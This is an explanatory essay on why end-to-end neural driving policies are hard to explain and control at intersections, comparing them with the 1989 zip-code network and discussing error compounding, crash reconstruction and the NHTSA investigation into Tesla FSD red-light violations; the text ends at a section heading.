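# Why end-to-end driving networks are hard to explain and to control at intersections

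## How a network learns to drive and what an intersection demands

An end-to-end driving policy is a learned system that turns a car's sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking. Engineers train it as a whole, on recordings of human driving or on scores for its own driving, and write few or no traffic rules into it. In machine learning, a policy is whatever chooses an action in each situation, and *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) defines it formally as a mapping from states to a probability distribution over actions. Such policies now drive cars on public roads in many countries. When one makes a wrong decision at an intersection, its developers often cannot explain why, and they have no line of code to correct.

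The older design, the modular system, splits driving into separately specified parts for perceiving, predicting and planning. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) give the example of Stanley, the car that won the US defence research agency's desert race in 2005. Its software had about thirty modules in six layers.

### One camera frame, two designs

Suppose a car is waiting at dusk to turn left at a green light. A camera frame shows an oncoming van, a pedestrian on the far kerb, and the glow of headlights on the wet road beside the van. The glow comes from a second car hidden by the van.

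In a modular system, the perception module reduces this frame to a list: a box for the van, with its position, size and speed, another box for the pedestrian, and the state of the traffic light. The prediction module extends each box a few seconds into the future. The planning module applies rules and cost functions to those forecasts and selects "hold at the line", which a control module converts into brake pressure. Some of these modules may themselves be neural networks, but the design is still modular because people specified what passes between them. Each hand-over therefore leaves a record that an engineer can read. If the car pulls out in front of the van, the log will show whether the van was missing from the list, the forecast had it slowing down, or the planner ranked the options badly. Tampuu and colleagues count this as a major advantage of the design.

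The drawback is that the list leaves out anything that is not an object with a bounding box, such as a glow on the road, and the planner cannot recover it. Tampuu and colleagues also describe a ball that rolls into the road. On a residential street a child may follow it, so the car should slow down, but on a motorway hard braking may be more dangerous than hitting the ball. Engineers of a modular system have to think of "ball" as a category beforehand and set how strongly the planner should avoid it in each setting, then do the same for every other rare thing that matters.

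An end-to-end policy receives the same frame as an array of pixel values, usually together with other camera views, the last few seconds of video and the car's speed. Each layer of the network combines its inputs according to learned weights and passes the results on. The last layer outputs the steering and acceleration, or the planned path. The van, the light and the glow can all affect the calculations along the way, but nobody assigned any layer to represent them. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) built such a network at the chip maker Nvidia and noted in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that they could not cleanly separate the part that extracts features from the part that steers. This makes the network's decisions harder to explain. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* that it is often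 unclear whether an explanation of such a network concerns what it detected, how it related those things to one another, or how it arrived at an action.

### Learning from drivers and from scores

Most end-to-end policies start from imitation learning: a car records its sensor data along with what the human driver did, and training fits the network to those pairs. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the objective as

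minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is a recorded observation, aᵢ is the driver's action at that moment, F is the network, θ is its set of adjustable weights, and ℓ measures the difference between the network's action and the driver's. For ℓ, Codevilla and colleagues use the squared difference in steering plus a weighted squared difference in acceleration. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the sum, makes the changes and repeats.

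That formula does not include traffic law. When a recording shows both a red light and a braking car ahead, a network that brakes for the light scores the same as one that brakes because of the car. The second network shows causal confusion, meaning that it has learned to act on something that accompanies the right action instead of on the action's cause.

The formula also assumes that the observation determines the action. This is false at intersections, where the same view can come before a left turn, a right turn or neither. If half the recorded drivers steered left and half steered equally far right, the network minimizes the squared difference by going straight, which none of the drivers did. Codevilla and colleagues therefore added a route command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", to the network's inputs.

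Reinforcement learning trains a network without a driver's example. The network acts, usually in a simulator, a reward function scores each step, and training strengthens the actions that lead to a high total. Atakishiyev and colleagues write the total from time t onwards as Rₜ = Σᵢ γ^(i−t) r(sᵢ, aᵢ), with i running from t to the end of the drive. Here r is the reward for an action in a given state, and γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because the total includes later rewards, a turn that resembles a good driver's but ends in a collision three seconds later scores badly. Imitation compares each moment with the recording and never takes that collision into account. But somebody has to write the reward function, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, warn that simple rewards for making progress and avoiding collisions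 may encourage risky driving. They also knew of no result in which end-to-end training by reinforcement learning competed with imitation, although it worked as a second stage after imitation. Companies have since taken it up, including Waymo, whose *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes rewards and penalties in simulation as the inner loop of its training.

Many networks score a set of candidate trajectories rather than producing a single path directly. Each trajectory is a path with speeds for the next few seconds, and the car follows the best one. In the version Chen and colleagues describe, the candidates come from a fixed library of expert driving or from a model of how the car can physically move. The network gives each trajectory τ a cost c(τ), and the system selects the one with the lowest cost. Training pushes the cost of the human driver's trajectory below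 that of the alternatives.

For the car at the green light, the candidates might include holding at the line at a cost of 0.8, creeping forward at 0.9 and turning at once at 2.1 (invented numbers). Chen and colleagues say such methods make decisions easier to interpret, and an engineer who logs the costs can see which alternatives were rejected and by how much. But the engineer can't tell from the log why turning at once received a cost of 2.1, because that number depends on the learned weights, just as a steering angle would if the network produced one directly.

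### From ALVINN to the cars of 2026

Driving networks have chosen among candidates since the field began. In the late 1980s, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarse laser range image. Its 45 direction outputs each represented a curvature between sharp left and sharp right, and the van followed the most active one. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images, and it then drove a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. He reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a later version learned to imitate a human driver in under five minutes from the driver's reactions.

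The first ALVINN had only 29 units between input and output, so Pomerleau could draw the weights of a single unit and recognise a filter for the left edge of the road. The network already failed at intersections, because at a fork it could favour two widely different directions, and the steering swung back and forth between them.

In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia described a network that steered using one front camera and had about 250,000 parameters. They called it DAVE-2, and later papers call it PilotNet. The team had collected about 72 hours of driving by then. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time. That figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, and the training data contained only lane keeping, so the result doesn't show how well the network would handle intersections. According to Chen and colleagues, the field changed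 again around 2021, when researchers began to combine several kinds of sensor and to use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

The systems now on the road are much larger. Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, said in the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that the input for 30 seconds of driving is roughly two billion tokens, the small pieces into which a network divides its data. The output is two tokens, the next steering and the next acceleration. In June 2026 the software was in 1.3 million cars, and Tesla ran robotaxis without supervision in Austin, Houston and Dallas. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) that by early December the company had 1.7 million paying users and had begun releasing version 15 in North America.

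Tesla gave up a modular system for one it describes as end-to-end. In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy said that the modular approach had been much easier to debug. The company dropped it because engineers could not write down what people want from a driver, such as how early to brake for an obstacle, and because information got lost between perception and planning. The British company Wayve makes the same choice. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, spoke of replacing the whole stack of components with one end-to-end network.

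Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes a mixed design. One component combines camera, laser and radar data into objects and learned features, and a second, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories, which a separate validation layer checks. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo favours fewer and larger models but warns that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures". Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, gave another reason in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): even the best models hallucinate, and a car on the road has no refresh button.

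The companies' systems differ less than these labels suggest. In *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Understanding AI quotes the Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training and does not specify the architecture. During training, error signals pass back through all of Waymo's components too. Tesla's network can also produce outputs for vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, which Elluswamy recommends using for debugging.

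For explaining a decision, it matters more whether these readable outputs feed into the decision or only accompany it. Elluswamy says they are auxiliary at Tesla, where the car uses only the control actions. At Waymo they feed into the decoder, along with learned features that nobody can read off as a list. This gives Waymo's engineers a better starting point for explaining a decision, but they still can't explain it fully.

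### What one intersection decision contains

The car at the green light must determine five things before it moves. The first is which way to go, which has to come from the navigation system or the passenger because the camera image cannot supply it. The second is which signal applies. Several lights may be in view, some of them for other lanes, and an arrow or a police officer's hand signal may override the plain green. The third is who has priority. On a plain green, the oncoming van goes first, and so does a pedestrian crossing the road the car will turn into.

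Deciding whether the gap is large enough is partly arithmetic. A van 60 metres away at 15 metres per second arrives in four seconds. If the turn takes five seconds, the car must wait. At 90 metres the van takes six seconds to arrive, which leaves a margin of one second if it does not speed up. The car has to estimate all these quantities, and how large the margin should be is a matter of judgement.

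Last, the car has to stop waiting at some point. If the oncoming stream never breaks, many human drivers edge forward and complete the turn as the light changes. Doing this too early is dangerous, but waiting indefinitely blocks the road behind. The traffic code, a good map and a clear view are usually enough to work out the signal and who has priority, but not how long to wait. Elluswamy's case against handwritten rules is most persuasive here.

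A modular system can handle each of these judgements in a separate component. In an end-to-end policy, all five show up only in the trajectory. A car that turns across the van's path may have misidentified the signal, estimated the van's speed poorly, or been trained on data from drivers who accepted small gaps, and its trajectory could look the same in every case.

### Understanding, explaining and controlling

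Complaints that a driving network is a "black box" combine three questions with different answers. One is whether people can understand the network in general. Its developers already do in a literal sense, since they have every weight and can recompute every output. Zablocki and colleagues observe that such an exhaustive description counts as a complete explanation but may still be incomprehensible. A useful explanation would be shorter and would describe what the network responds to across many situations.

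Explaining one decision is a narrower task. Zablocki and colleagues adopt a test from Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz. Under this test, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The explanation also has to be faithful, meaning it names what actually produced the decision. "The car stopped for the pedestrian" is plausible whenever a pedestrian is in view, but it is false if the car would have stopped even on an empty street.

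Controlling the network is a separate problem from explaining it. A route command can make the car turn left even though nobody knows how the network carries out the turn. Conversely, an engineer may prove that the network responded to the wrong traffic light and still not know how to change the weights to fix this fault without affecting the rest of the driving.

How much explanation is enough depends on who is asking. Passengers have little time and want to know whether to trust the car. The user studies that Zablocki and colleagues review found that explanations increased trust more when they came before the car acted, and that too much information made people anxious. A risk specific to passengers is that an explanation chosen for its effect on trust may reassure them without being faithful.

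Engineers have more patience, and they look for situations in which the car fails repeatedly and for the inputs responsible, so that they can improve the next version. An investigator after a crash needs an exhaustive and precise account of a single decision, because liability may depend on it. That can require the car's logs, the training data and the company's own test results. A regulator deciding whether the car may drive at all must consider intersections it has not reached yet, so a faithful account of one past turn helps only as far as it also holds for the next one.

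## Why a wrong decision in traffic costs more than a misread zip code

Engineers built neural networks they could not fully explain long before such networks drove through city traffic. One of the best known, from 1989, read handwritten digits in the zip codes used to sort US mail. It was opaque in much the same way as a driving network, but this troubled few people. A post office can set a doubtful envelope aside, and misreading one envelope does not change the next. A car halfway through a left turn cannot set a doubtful decision aside, and a wrong decision changes the situation it must handle next.

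### The zip code network of 1989

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained on 7,291 digits and tested on another 2,007, all from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Postal Service contractors had already located each zip code and separated its digits, a task the team called very hard in itself. The network received one digit at a time, as a 16-by-16 grid of grey values.

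The zip code network's first layer had twelve "feature maps". Each map applied one set of 25 weights to every small patch of the image, so it responded to the same pattern, such as an edge, anywhere in the image. Two further layers combined these responses and fed ten output units, one for each digit. The network's answer was the digit whose unit was most active. Because the units in a map shared their weights, the network had only 9,760 adjustable numbers for its 64,660 connections. Nvidia's driving network of 2016 had about 25 times as many adjustable numbers.

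After 23 passes through the training data, the network misread 10 of the training digits and 102 (5.0%) of the test digits, which it had not seen before. If errors were independent, the chance of reading all five digits of a zip code correctly would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so almost one code in four would contain a mistake. The true share would probably be somewhat lower, because a careless writer makes several digits in the same code hard to read, which concentrates the errors in fewer codes.

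That error rate would be too high for a post office, but the network did not have to classify every digit. LeCun and colleagues let it reject a digit when the activations of its two most active output units were too close. If the unit for 4 stood at 0.6 and the unit for 9 at 0.5, for example, a person could read the digit instead. The team had to reject 12.1% of the test set to bring the error rate on the remaining digits down to 1%.

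The network would hand over about 243 of the 2,007 digits to a person and misread about 18 of the rest. The person would prevent about 84 mistakes but would also have to look at about 159 digits that the network had read correctly. A larger share of complete codes would need checking. Under the same assumption of independence, only 52% of them would have no rejected digits, and about 5% of those would still contain an error. These figures are slightly optimistic because the team chose the rejection threshold using the test digits.

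The option to reject digits was central to how the team judged its work. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) had already described a recogniser that rejected a small share of digits to achieve a very low error rate on the rest. The 1989 team's companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, reports a second network that needed to reject only 9% of handwritten digits for the same 1% error. It adds that users care less about the raw error rate than about how many cases they must reject to reach a given accuracy.

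### Why few people minded that it was opaque

LeCun and colleagues could interpret some of the network's small weight patterns as detectors of edges or spots, but they had no similar explanation of how the later layers combined these features to recognize a 7. In the companion paper, they sorted the second network's errors by cause. About half came from cutting the zip code into digits incorrectly, and another quarter came from wrong labels in the data. Some of the remaining digits were ambiguous even to people, and in a few cases the network went wrong "for no discernible reason".

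The team could explain most of these errors without examining the network's internals. For example, anyone can see why a 5 missing its top stroke was misread. The few errors the team could not explain did not matter much either, because the team knew how often errors occurred and had a way to reduce them.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as tasks that need no explanations. It exempts a task if mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so well that they trust it despite its imperfections. A mistake in collision avoidance can kill hundreds of people, so high stakes alone do not make an explanation necessary. A later review, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), is stricter. It also gives mail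 sorting as an example, but describes the exempt cases as both well known and without serious consequences, and collision avoidance would fail the second condition.

On the more generous reading, a driving network could qualify for the exemption through testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim doubt this is possible for complex tasks, because nobody can list all the situations in which the system might fail. Testing is much easier for digits. The 2,007 test digits were a fair sample of the mail in Buffalo, and the network's answer to one digit did not affect which digit came next. As long as the handwriting stayed similar, the test predicted the error rate in use, and a post office could rely on that number without knowing how the network worked.

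### No tray for doubtful cases

For the car waiting to turn left, the two best options were holding at the line and creeping forward, with invented costs of 0.8 and 0.9. Because these costs are close, the postal rule would reject the case and pass it to a person. But while the car waits for an answer, it is holding at the line, which is one of the two options. A moving car has even less of a neutral choice, since doing nothing means continuing at the same speed.

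Doubtful cases would also come too fast. If a car planned a new trajectory ten times a second and rejected the same share of cases as the zip code network did, it would call for help more than once a second.

The zip code system processed 10 to 12 digits a second, including the time to take the picture. If it had been ten times slower, the envelopes would only have waited longer. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres in one second, about three times its length. Hesitating is also dangerous when the car is starting from a standstill. If it turns ahead of a van six seconds away, it has only one second to spare, and a one-second hesitation uses up that margin.

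This time limit also restricts which kind of AI can make the decision. Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so it uses them to give hints to a faster system that drives the car. The slower, more deliberate model can therefore inform a split-second decision but cannot review it before the car acts.

### How one error leads to the next

Misreading a digit in one zip code has no effect on the next envelope, but each driving action helps determine what the cameras record a moment later. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, a 2026 paper on steering, describes how each small difference from the expert's steering moves the car slightly off the expert's path. The differences add up, and the car reaches positions that are rare or absent in the training data, where its steering is likely to be even worse.

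Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the trained policy, π* is the expert, and J is the expected total cost of each over T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert encountered. If the steps were independent and each mistake cost 1, the expected extra cost would be only Tε.

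With an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, the extra cost is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if the cases are independent. For the imitating driver, the upper bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much.

The square appears because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. A network can have an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps if it has a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one at later steps on the expert's path. If that first mistake takes the car into situations the network never learned to handle, and each of the 100 steps incurs the full cost of 1, the expected total cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the risk is instead spread evenly over the steps, the expected total is about 5.

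The figure of 10 is a worst-case bound. Ross and colleagues give examples that reach it, so nobody can lower it for imitation in general, but a particular policy may stay far below it. How far depends largely on whether the car can recover from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, uTε, for a policy with error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the remaining drive if the expert takes over right after it. This number is small when a car drifts slightly in its lane, because a good driver can bring it back to the middle within a few steps, but it may be very large when the car has pulled out in front of a van, because later steering can't undo the turn.

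To get a low error rate in those situations, engineers have to train the policy on them. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". The policy drives, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the policy gets into, and the engineers add these examples to the training data and retrain. This is harmless in a racing game, but on a public road it means letting an imperfect policy make its mistakes among other people, unless engineers can use a simulator instead.

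The T² bound treats an action as either the same as the expert's or different, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a network will almost never match the driver's angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that would settle by itself after a disturbance.

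The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues covers policies that learn only from expert recordings and whose action is a smooth, fixed function of the current state. More complex policies can avoid the exponential growth in errors. In their simulations, a diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise, did better than simple imitation, and committing to several actions at a time helped further. Recordings that vary enough around the expert's usual path can also limit the errors. These results give a reason for design choices that are already popular in robotics, but neither the exponential growth nor the figure of 10 is a forecast for a given car.

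*Sequence of Expert* (2025) still calls accumulated errors a critical challenge for imitation-based planners in closed-loop use, where the car's own actions change what happens next. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which covers a small policy trained in a driving simulator, treats low error on recorded driving as necessary but not sufficient for good driving. The test on the 2,007 Buffalo digits gave a post office nearly all the information it needed, but a similar test of a driving network would not measure how errors build on each other.

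The digits were independent partly by design. Ross and colleagues also applied DAgger to handwriting recognition, where a program can use the letters it has already read to help identify the next one. One misread letter can then cause it to misread the letters that follow. These errors end with the word, though, and they don't change the writing on the page.

### Checking the answer and answering for the harm

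Some of the Buffalo zip code digits were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, but any literate person could read most of them correctly. At an intersection, the closest thing to a label is what the recorded driver did, and another careful driver might have waited for the next gap and also been right. The outcome doesn't show whether the decision was right either. If the car waits, nobody learns whether the gap was large enough. If it turns too late and an oncoming van brakes hard, the recording still shows a completed left turn without a collision.

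A misread zip code usually delays a letter until someone at the wrong post office reads the rest of the address. The delay can do harm, for instance if the letter contains a court date, but mainly to people who chose to use the mail. A car that makes a wrong turn can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to rely on its software. The pedestrian's family, the police and the insurers will want to know who was at fault, and they will not be satisfied with an average error rate.

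In May 2016, a Tesla controlled by Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck in Florida that the system had failed to detect, and the Tesla's driver died. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* noted that Tesla told drivers to pay attention to the road and warned that the system could struggle in bright sunlight. Such warnings put much of the responsibility on the driver. A driverless taxi has no driver, so questions about a crash go to the company.

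According to the article, engineers can make a network report how confident it is, but finding out how it reached its decision is much harder. The zip code system needed only a confidence figure for its rejection rule, while someone who has to assign blame also needs to know why the network made its decision. Karl Iagnemma, who then headed the self-driving start-up nuTonomy, called the output of end-to-end training "a fairly inscrutable function". He also warned against concluding from a single accident that the developers had been reckless. Even a safe system will have some accidents, so regulators also look at crash rates, but those rates cannot show what caused a particular crash.

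### When a person can step in

A supervised car, like the post office, has a person to fall back on, but that person's job is much harder than the postal clerk's. The network flags a digit for the clerk, who can take as long as necessary to read it. A supervising driver has to recognise a mistake before it becomes irreversible, and may get no warning because the network can be confident and wrong.

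A car approaching a red light at 50 km/h must start braking about 32 metres before the line if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. A driver who takes over needs about a second to react and can then brake twice as hard, so they must start to react about 30 metres before the line. That leaves the driver two metres, or roughly 0.15 seconds, to notice that the car has not started braking. A driver who waits to be sure that the car has missed the light will be too late. To be safe, the driver has to expect the error and intervene in some cases where the car would have stopped anyway.

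Those interventions also hide information, because once the driver has braked, nobody can observe what the car would have done. Waymo similarly argues that driving without a human in the car reveals new situations that supervisors might unconsciously smooth over. The company has an interest in saying so, since it has far more driverless miles than its rivals.

Driverless taxis can ask a remote person for help, which is closer to the postal arrangement. A power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025 tested this system. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm the decision. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the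 congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's option to reject worked in that the cars requested confirmation before acting, and Waymo says the same procedure had handled smaller outages. It failed because the requests came all at once and the cars waited for answers in the road. Unread envelopes can sit in a tray without obstructing anyone, but a car that stops inside an intersection blocks the traffic behind it, possibly including an ambulance, and other drivers have to steer around it.

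Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". A post office that simply lowered its rejection threshold would have a shorter queue but misread more codes. Waymo is trying to avoid that trade-off by supplying the missing context, though its account includes no figures on the effect. During the power cut, the company eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. Parking is the closest a car can come to safely setting a case aside, and the car has to do it before or after the intersection.

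## Reconstructing a wrong decision at an intersection

After a car makes a wrong decision at an intersection, investigators first have to find out what the car sensed, what it planned, which software it was running and whether a person intervened. A witness can usually say that the car crossed on red, but not whether its cameras had a clear view of the light. Most of this information has to come from the car's own records, which the manufacturer normally holds.

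### The records an investigator needs

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, listed such records in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Tesla was to state how its system had classified the traffic lights, signs and lane markings facing the car, whether those classifications were correct, and whether they conflicted with the map. NHTSA also asked which movement and lane the system had planned, what the system had displayed to the driver and what alerts it had given, and when the driver had steered, braked or pressed the accelerator.

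For every incident, Tesla also had to report the driving software and map versions. A software update can replace all of a network's weights, so two cars of the same model may be running different networks. If the manufacturer has not kept the old weights, nobody can examine the network that made the decision.

The driver's inputs matter because a driver can cause or hide an error. If the driver pressed the accelerator, the network may have been commanding a stop. If the driver braked just before a collision, the system may have been off at impact even though it created the danger. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised Tesla on this point in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026). In its safety statistics, Tesla attributes a crash to its Full Self-Driving software only if the software was active within five seconds of the crash, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30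 seconds. If a driver took over ten seconds before impact, the crash would fall under the federal rule but Tesla would not count it.

The senators also point out that Tesla receives no automatic report when a crash destroys the equipment that sends it. The event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data such as speed and braking around a crash, may still be readable, but it usually holds no camera images, so it can show that the car failed to brake for a light but not whether the light was visible.

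### Running the recording again

An engineer can replay the decision if the records are good enough. They load the software, map and camera settings from the day of the incident and feed in the recorded images, speeds and route commands in their original order. The network calculates a trajectory for each moment, and the engineer compares it with the one in the car's log. If the trajectories match, the engineer has reproduced the decision and can study it repeatedly.

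Replaying the saved data through the network may not reproduce the original decision. The most obvious reason is that the software has changed. Running the current version shows whether today's network makes the mistake, which is useful to know but doesn't explain why the old one made it. Missing history is harder to notice. Suppose a network uses the last 30 seconds of driving, but the car saved only ten. If a lorry hid the traffic light during those ten seconds, the original network may have retained earlier information that the light was red, which the replayed network never received.

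The chips that run these networks may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of the result. This is usually harmless, but it can change which trajectory the system selects when two candidates have almost the same score. Dropped frames and compressed video can also change the selection.

Even an exact replay is valid only while the car does what it did on the road. If a corrected network waits at the line where the real car set off, the next recorded image will still show the view from inside the intersection. The other road users will also repeat their recorded movements, so a van that braked for the car will brake again even though the car is no longer in its way.

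To find out what would have happened instead, the engineer needs a closed-loop simulator, like the ones companies use for training, which redraws the camera views and simulates how other road users react. The result depends on assumptions about those reactions. For example, if an oncoming van is travelling at 15 metres per second and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react instead of 1, the van gets 7.5 metres closer before it starts to brake, which may decide whether the simulated vehicles collide.

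### An invented case: setting off on red

The following case is invented. A car with a supervising driver is waiting at a red light behind a grey pickup. Both are in the lane for going straight on, which matches the car's route command. The lane to their left is for left turns and has its own signal. That signal changes to a green arrow, and one second later the pickup drives off, although the light for its lane is still red. After another second the car sets off too. It crosses the stop line, and half a second later the driver brakes. The car stops six metres inside the intersection, and nobody is hurt.

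The wrong decision has at least three possible causes. The network may have missed the red light, perhaps because of low sun, and waited only because the pickup was in the way. It may have detected both signals but treated the green arrow as its own. Or, in a case of causal confusion, it may have detected the red light correctly and followed the pickup anyway, because it had learned from many recordings that drivers set off when the vehicle ahead does.

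The timing does not settle the matter. The car moved two seconds after the arrow changed and one second after the pickup left, and either delay would be an ordinary reaction. In a modular system, the log would separate the causes:

| Cause | Signals detected | Signal assigned to the car's lane | Planner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the red light | Green arrow only | None | Go, because the road ahead is clear |
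| Read another lane's signal | Red light and green arrow | Green arrow | Go, because the signal is green |
| Followed the pickup | Red light and green arrow | Red light | Go, because keeping up with the pickup outweighed the red light |

This log would show an engineer where to look, but it might not fully explain the decision. If the module that assigns signals to lanes is itself a neural network, the engineer would know that it had selected the arrow but would still have to find out why.

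An end-to-end policy's log might contain the camera images, the speed, the route command and the chosen trajectory. It might also contain the costs of the alternatives, say 0.6 for setting off and 1.4 for waiting (again invented). These entries could be identical for all three causes. Replaying the unaltered recording would not distinguish the causes either, because the network would set off again in each case.

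Suppose the car's display showed a red light for its lane. In the modular system, this would rule out the first two causes, because the planner uses the same list of signals. In a network like Tesla's, which produces the readable outputs alongside the decision, the part that calculates the trajectory may not have used the red light. A display showing green would make it more likely that the network misread the light, since both outputs draw on much of the same network, but it would not prove it. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any "conflicts between system indications and planned driving responses".

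In Waymo's system, the detected objects do feed into the decision, so a red light missing from them would be good evidence for the first cause. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the learned features could still contain information about the light.

### The US investigation into red-light violations

NHTSA is investigating real incidents that resemble the invented one. On 7 October 2025 it opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's software for driving on city streets and motorways. Despite its name, the version in customers' cars requires an attentive driver at all times. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the inquiry covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. When it opened the inquiry, the agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

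In six of the crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. Another 18 complaints and one media report alleged that a car failed to stop fully or to stay stopped at a red light, or failed to detect and display the signal correctly. Other reports described cars entering opposing lanes, or going straight from a lane marked for turning.

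These numbers don't give an error rate because complaints are voluntary and the agency did not yet know how far the cars had driven with FSD engaged. It later asked Tesla for monthly FSD mileage.

NHTSA named no cause when it opened the case, and the available evidence is mixed. At least some of the cars in the red-light crashes appear to have stopped completely before entering the intersection. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that investigators concluded from this that the fault might lie in the system's decisions rather than its detection of the lights. The agency's opening document and its letter to Tesla contain no such conclusion. The inference is also weak, because the car in the invented case stops completely too and could still have missed the red light or misread the arrow.

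A Houston driver told NHTSA in 2024 that the car drove through red lights and also stopped at green ones, TribLive reported. This suggests a fault in detection, since following the vehicle ahead would not easily explain stopping at a green light on an open road. But this is one owner's account of one car, and it may describe a different fault from the one behind the crashes.

Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. This suggests that something about the place contributed, such as the position of the signals, the lane layout or an error in the map. NHTSA says that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but does not say what Tesla changed. Correcting the map would suggest a different cause than retraining the network would. Reproducing the original error would also require the old software and the old map, because a drive through the intersection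 with current software would test the repaired system.

By December 2025, when NHTSA sent its letter, the total had risen to 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. The agency asked for answers by 19 January 2026 but extended the deadline several times. In January, Tesla said it still had to review 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day, to find the relevant incidents. It expected to prepare detailed answers for ten incidents a week (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). If the 80 reports described separate incidents, preparing the answers would take about eight weeks. In February, Tesla told NHTSA that it also had to convert the video, the recorder data and the messages between the cars' components into readable files.

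For some incidents, the data do not exist in the agreed form. In a memo of 20 March, NHTSA accepted a plan under which Tesla would supply data where it had them and a "detailed narrative response" where it did not. The last deadline for the crash timelines was 17 April 2026. A narrative may help investigators understand what happened, but they cannot replay it, and it comes from the company under investigation. Under an earlier March memo from NHTSA, Tesla's answers about its own tests and software changes cover only FSD (Supervised), the current name, although the investigation also covers versions labelled FSD (Beta).

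As of 2 September 2026, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall, according to Sina. News reports sometimes confuse it with a separate inquiry into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust. NHTSA upgraded that inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026. It covers 3.2 million cars, and the upgrade is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

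The public record therefore shows that cars with FSD engaged drove into intersections on red, and did so repeatedly in at least one place. It does not show how the system interpreted the signals, what it planned, or which software versions were involved. Tesla may have given NHTSA some of this information, but the agency's memos list only what the company was due to send.

### The stop-sign crash in Buena Vista

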